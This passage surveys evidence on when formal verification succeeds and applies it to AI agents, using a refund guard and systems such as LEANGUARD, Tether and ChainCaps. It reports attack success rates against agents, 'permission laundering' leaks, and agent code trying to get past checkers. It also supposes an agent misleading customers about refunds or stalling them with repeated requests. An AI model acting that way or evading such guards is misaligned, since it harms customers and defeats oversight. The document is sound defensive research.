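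Woodcock and colleagues report that the formal team finished at least three months before the conventional one, and that each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. Two bugs later turned up in the floating-point microcode. A translation program introduced one, and an engineer introduced the other while optimising the program's output by hand.

The T800 had a published standard, and its proof replaced expensive testing. Airbus's proofs also replaced tests. In both cases, the company saved money on work it had to do anyway, so *recoverable cost* did not depend on customers paying extra for a proof. VIPER's proof, by contrast, gave customers little reason to buy a slow chip.

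Reuse also reduces the work. Collins spent about 3,390 hours on its first processor proof, which covered 11 instructions, or 308 hours each. A second project covered 57 instructions of another processor at about 38 hours each, or roughly 2,200 hours in total. The team reused libraries and proof strategies, but the second processor was also simpler and its designers had made it easy to verify. The figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

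High stakes alone are not sufficient, as SDI shows. Cost mainly determines whether anyone finishes a proof and keeps the product going.

### What practitioners name as decisive

Woodcock and colleagues collected information on 62 industrial projects between November 2007 and December 2008. They sent an open invitation to as many groups as they could. People who had worked on the projects completed questionnaires for 56 of them, and information on the other six came from published accounts. In *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter report on the same data, Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues list transport as the largest field, with 16 projects, followed by finance, with 12.

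Nearly all respondents (92%) said that formal methods had improved quality, and none said it had fallen. Those who reported lower costs outnumbered those who reported higher costs by five to one, but more than half reported no effect or had no data. Certification standards applied to only 30% of the projects, so regulation is not necessary, though it may help. An earlier study of 12 industrial cases, published in 1993, concluded that regulators' support had encouraged companies to adopt formal methods.

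The survey cannot show which features separate success from failure, because it contains almost no failures. 95% of respondents agreed that formal methods had been successful in their project, and the other 5% had mixed opinions. Bicarregui and colleagues warn that the data "does not form a basis for general inferences".

Ter Beek and colleagues chose their cases from their own experience and added accounts from Amazon and from ASML, which makes machines for printing microchips. They also cite a survey that asked 130 experts what prevents wider use of formal methods. The most common answer, from 71.5%, was that engineers lack training. The next most common, at 66.9% each, were that academic tools are limited and not professionally maintained, and that formal methods are poorly integrated into companies' design processes. These answers concern adoption, and a method may still work well for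 the few engineers who know it.

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, asked more directly when verification is worthwhile. They interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Participants most often mentioned how critical the software is (22 interviews), followed by well-defined requirements (11), wide use of the code (eight), and stable or easily maintained proofs and code (four). These answers support recoverable cost and a stable specification as conditions for success. But the counts come from what people mentioned in conversation, not from ranking a fixed list. Most of the participants were researchers, and 17 of the 30 had helped develop tools they used.

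In 19 of the interviews, people said that verification takes a lot of expertise, which is not one of the seven conditions. An early project at Collins suggests it should be. Engineers there tried to specify a small real-time executive, a program that schedules other programs, but Woodcock and colleagues report that the project failed because the specification language was too complex and the tools could not support proofs. The seL4 project later verified a program of this kind. The list therefore needs an eighth condition, that people with the right skills and tools are available, unless we count their absence as part of the cost. AI agents that write proofs are making this condition easier to meet.

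### Why the successes are a biased sample

People usually try formal methods first on systems that look suitable. Suppose companies attempt proofs on 90 simple systems and 10 complicated ones, and half the proofs in each group succeed. Someone who studied only the 50 successes would find that 45 involved simple systems and might conclude that simplicity was the reason, although it made no difference to the success rate.

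The same selection happens within projects. Miller reports that every system his company examined had large parts suitable for model checking. But the company's engineers looked for those parts and checked them, so their results provide little evidence about the rest of each system.

Companies also have little reason to publish failures. VIPER is well documented because the dispute over its proof led to an outside review and a lawsuit. The VAX kernel is well documented because its builders wrote about it afterwards. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the papers they used usually describe successful projects. They also found that a large share of the projects they first selected had ended at or soon after completion, so even a published success may not have lasted.

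Several favourable features also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Railways and aircraft have precise requirements, regulators, long product lives and engineers who are used to investigating accidents. A company that pays for proof probably also takes more care over design and testing, so we cannot tell from Line 14's record how much of its safety came from the proof. Twelve cases are also too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, since seven yes/no conditions have 128 possible combinations.

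Comparisons within one industry or product avoid part of this problem. Airbus's control programs and camera networks for aircraft face the same regulators and a similar safety culture, but only the control programs have a specification for what matters most. This makes the specification itself more likely to be important. The best comparison for judging the effect of proof is still the random testing of CompCert and its unverified competitors.

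Collins took part in a similar experiment on the control software of an uncrewed aircraft. Two teams worked from the same requirements, one using model checking and the other using testing. The model-checking team found 12 errors, while the testing team found none despite spending almost 50% more time. But the testing team did not run a full test programme, and three of the 12 errors concerned requirements that the developers had not yet implemented. The organisers had also chosen this part of the software because it suited a model checker.

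## Which conditions an AI agent could be built to meet

Engineers gave railways and kernels many of the features that made proof possible, and they can do the same for an AI agent. For example, they can replace the agent's command line with a few narrow tools, or let it handle only one kind of request. These restrictions make proof easier but limit what the agent can do.

### An agent that issues refunds

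Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. A language model talks to customers and proposes refunds, but only a small program, the guard, can send money. For a given order, let P be the amount the customer paid, R the total of earlier refunds, and r the refund that the model now proposes. The guard allows it only if

R + r ≤ P, r > 0, and the recipient is the payer.

If a customer paid $80 and has already received $30 back, the guard allows a further $50 but refuses $60.

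The shop wants to prove that R never exceeds P and that every refund goes to the payer. The guard handles one request at a time, and R includes refunds that the guard has allowed but the bank has not yet completed.

| Event | Effect | Why the invariant survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes something that is not a valid request | None | R does not change |
| The guard refuses a request | None | R does not change |
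| The guard allows a request | R becomes R + r, and then the payment starts | The guard has checked the new total and the recipient |
| The bank completes a refund | None | R already includes it |
| The bank reports that a refund failed | R becomes R − r | R falls |

The invariant holds at the start because R is zero, and every event preserves it, so by induction it holds after any number of events. None of the five arguments depends on what the model writes, so the proof, like PocketFlow's, covers any model.

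The condition r > 0 is easy to overlook. Without it, the model could refund $80, propose a refund of −$80, and then refund $80 again. If the payment service ignored the negative refund, the customer would receive $160 while the shop's record showed R = 80, and the inequality would hold throughout. Counting unfinished refunds in R prevents a similar error. Otherwise, two requests for $50 made in quick succession could both pass the check on an $80 order.

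*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a working guard of this type for customer-service agents. The guard records each approved action before carrying it out, and a Lean proof shows that it allows a tool call only if the written policy does. Sankar and colleagues tested it with five small models on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs without the guard and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with the guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

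Lean also searched for permitted alternatives to calls that the guard had refused. It found 88, of which 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method. So small models do get the recipient wrong, and the rule about the payer catches these mistakes.

### Where the refund proof stops

The proof does not show that a customer deserves a refund. Xiao (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, reports that a man in Hunan used AI to make pictures showing durians and other expensive fruit as rotten, claimed refunds on more than 100 orders, and resold the undamaged fruit. A court convicted him of fraud. The guard could have allowed all of these refunds, because he had paid for the orders and needed to ask for no more than he had paid.

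The guard also takes P from the order record. If someone has typed $800 instead of $80, the guard will allow $720 too much in refunds. Even an accurate record can miss money that moves elsewhere. *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide for shops from the payment company Stripe, warns that a customer who paid by bank debit may receive the money twice if the shop issues a refund while the customer's bank is disputing the payment. The shop could count known disputes in R, but it cannot stop a bank from opening one later. In the proof, a later dispute would be an extra event that the guard doesn't control, like a train passing a red signal.

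Stripe itself enforces the guard's two main rules. It refuses refunds that total more than the original charge, and it sends refunds only to the original payment method. But an agent may have other ways to move money. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes tools that let an agent set up recipients and transfer funds, with approval for sensitive transfers. An agent with such a tool could pay anyone without violating the refund invariant. The shop can withhold the tool, or have one guard check every tool that moves money.

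Refusing a refund can harm a customer who is owed one. Suppose the customer has closed the account they paid from. The bank may take up to 30 days to return the money to the shop, which must then find another way to pay. The guard can't verify that a new account belongs to the same person, so it refuses the refund. The shop needs a further rule, such as passing every refused or failed refund to an employee within two days. A program can enforce that deadline but can't ensure that the employee decides fairly.

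The shop may also want a limit on its total losses. If the shop has 10,000 recent orders averaging $80, a tricked agent could refund $800,000 without breaking the rule. A cap of $2,000 a day would limit the damage, but if a faulty product led to $5,000 of valid claims in one day, some customers would have to wait.

### The conditions one by one

Companies usually give an agent something close to a *closed world* by restricting its job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 agents studied in detail followed workflows that people had designed in advance. In its wider survey, 68% of agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Companies chose these limits to make the agents reliable, so the loss of flexibility is evidently acceptable for many jobs. The figures are a year old, and companies may have given agents more freedom since then.

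A *stable specification* is available for part of most jobs. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools for retail, airline and telecom agents, but only for the parts of each company's policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes another guard, points out that fixed rules cannot interpret tool results in ordinary language, such as a courier's note that a parcel "arrived wet". Its guard labels such text so the rules can use it, but the result then depends on the labels being right.

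Whether an agent's actions have *defined semantics* depends on its tools. "Refund $50 on order 1234" has one meaning, but a command that runs a script could do almost anything. LEANGUARD refuses calls whose effects it cannot model. *Tether*, from Google DeepMind (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), is less restrictive. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and translates what the command did into 11 kinds of action, such as copying or uploading. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every action.

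If an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the "sensitive" label moved with the data. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes activity it cannot trace, such as database queries, and attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of what the agent writes. The approach also adds the operating-system kernel and the program that infers the actions to the trusted base.

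*Tractable state* is achievable if, as with refunds, the proof holds however much the agent remembers. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reduces the rules governing an agent's actions, budget and obligations to 273 reachable states and checks five invariants in all of them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that its invariants hold for any sequence of responses from models and tools, because only one component can change the shared state and that component checks the invariants before each change.

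A growing memory causes trouble when the rules depend on what the agent has read. Tether gives the agent's context a label that reflects the most sensitive data in it, and passes that label on to whatever the agent writes. None of the 11 actions lowers the context's label. An agent that kept one context for months would therefore have more and more of its output blocked, including notes unrelated to any secret. Engineers could start a fresh context for each task, but the agent would lose what it had learned from earlier tasks.

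Companies also replace their models often, while the draft aviation standard requires a frozen model. The refund proof still holds after a replacement, but an operator has to repeat the tests for each new version because the results can change. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments without a guard, direct attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against one model and 40.3% against a larger one from a later release. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement to an agent and reject every other change. A fixed set of tests avoids this problem, but "improvement" then means only a better score on those tests. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model stays the same but writes new instructions for itself, which become permanent only after passing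 tests that it cannot edit.

Engineers can achieve *complete mediation* over payments by giving the bank credentials only to the guard. How much this reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the job. Sankar and colleagues also tried LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where few tasks required a change, agents completed about 75% of tasks with or without the guard. These results are an extreme case, since a real company would permit some changes.

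A guard on tools does not check the agent's replies, which can also do harm. Attacks through the text of a reply succeeded in 41.0% of customer-service and travel runs without LEANGUARD and in 30.2% with it. A shop could restrict the agent to prepared messages, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

Refusal gives an agent a *safe fallback state* if someone can undo what it has already done. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even a complete backup may not be enough, because restoring an old copy of a file erases any edits a colleague has made since the agent changed it. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use and put 203 outside the safest class, including 115 in the least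 recoverable one. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were higher.

Few designs include a way to undo an agent's mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and ways to reverse effects on the outside world were even rarer. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. Another option is to delay such actions. For example, a shop could hold each refund for an hour to give an employee time to cancel it.

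Requiring approval or delaying an action doesn't help when waiting does harm. In DTap's medical tasks, LEANGUARD's read-only setting blocked even registering patients. For such jobs, engineers have to specify what the agent must do, as Airbus does for aircraft in flight, or arrange for a person to take over in time.

*Recoverable cost* is the easiest condition to meet. Sankar and colleagues' three policies took 583 lines of Lean, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, instead of at every call. The larger burdens are likely to be valid requests that the guard refuses and the work of reviewing the rules.

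### Making the decision-maker checkable

With a guard, an unverified language model still makes the decisions. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster used an older approach that makes the decision-maker itself simple enough to check. Their "rational agents" are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In a satellite or an uncrewed aircraft, conventional software controls the movement and the agent makes only the high-level choices.

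A model checker then runs the agent's program with every combination of information the agent might receive. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a framework that does this for a range of agent languages. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still uses this approach and notes that the checker examines the code the agent will actually run.

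Fisher and colleagues proved that a search robot leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. Failed proofs for a satellite exposed bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to move to two positions at once. But these guarantees cover only the agent's choices given its beliefs. If the robot's sensors miss a survivor under rubble, it may leave without violating the theorem.

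With this approach, a checker could prove that the refund agent never refuses a customer it believes is owed a refund, which the guard cannot guarantee. However, some other component would have to turn messages and photographs into beliefs such as "the item arrived broken", and programmers would have to write a plan for every kind of request. The shop would lose the language model's ability to handle requests nobody foresaw.

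An agent made of rules can still change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) describes agents whose plans have a finite number of states. After a learning program alters a plan, a verifier checks it again, and the agent repairs any plan that violates its constraints. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) relies on simulation instead of proof. When a diagnostic check fails, the method makes one of a few predefined edits: it adds a rule, deletes one or changes the order of priority. It then tests the edited rules in simulations it did not use to find the problem.

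Garrone tried this on a simplified stock-control task with limited money. When he removed a rule that smoothed out orders, ordering became erratic, and one edit fixed it. Other edits helped but broke a limit, so the method rejected them. No single edit could fix failures caused by a lack of money. Each change is easy to inspect, but the method provides no proof and works only for controllers that engineers can write as a short set of rules.

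Language models can also write the rules. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes a list of rules in advance, a model checker calculates how likely the list is to succeed, and the system runs the list unchanged. This saves programmers' time, but the system cannot query the language model when the list handles a situation badly.

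### Sorting the properties

Whether anyone can prove a property of an agent depends on what the property refers to.

| Group | Examples | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provable at the interface | Refunds never exceed the payment; the agent uses only approved tools | A guard that checks every relevant action |
| Provable only under a model of the world | The customer receives the money; a medicine does not harm the patient | True assumptions about banks or bodies |
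| No agreed formal statement | The agent is honest; a series of permitted acts does no harm | Agreement on what the words mean |

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists five types of property that a program can decide at the interface: where data may go, how much the agent may spend, which tools and destinations it must avoid, whether an action fits the state of the task, and whether the log is complete.

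A guard can stop an agent from ever taking a forbidden action by refusing the action when the agent attempts it, but it is harder to certify before a program runs that it will never attempt one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. If the requirement is instead that a program eventually answers every request, no such rules can identify all the violations either.

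These theorems apply to programs that can run forever. A deadline makes every such requirement checkable, although in the worst case the checker has to run the program for almost the whole period. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases were atypical and came from deliberately awkward programs. The results therefore matter most when an agent that writes code might be trying to get past its checker.

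### Could honesty and harm become provable?

One kind of harm from permitted acts has already moved into the first group. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document, summarise it and send messages, yet do harm by sending the summary to an outsider. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this "permission laundering". A rule about the movement of data can prevent this harm, which rules about single actions would miss. Their system attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists.

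Companies can also redesign a task to replace a vague question with a precise one. For example, it is hard to judge from a conversation whether a customer "agreed" to an exchange. LEANGUARD instead requires a confirmation that names the exact action and can be used only once. As AI makes rules easier to write and check, companies could do the same for other recurring disputes.

A precise rule usually captures only part of the original idea. Jiang and colleagues' system covers only data that moves openly through tools it can monitor. A shop could prove that its agent never reports a refund as issued unless the payment record agrees. The agent could still mislead a customer by writing "your refund is on its way" when it has evidence that the account is closed. It could also keep making permitted requests for more photographs until customers give up. A limit on requests would stop that tactic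 but not others. Sistla and colleagues think that no formal guard can prevent attacks that work purely through meaning without making the agent less useful.

The third group will probably shrink for narrow jobs, where the same harms recur and companies can write rules against them. It may grow for general-purpose agents, because each new kind of work brings harms nobody has yet described. ChainCaps started from a harm people already recognised, a leak of confidential information. People agree far less about when a persuasive message becomes dishonest.
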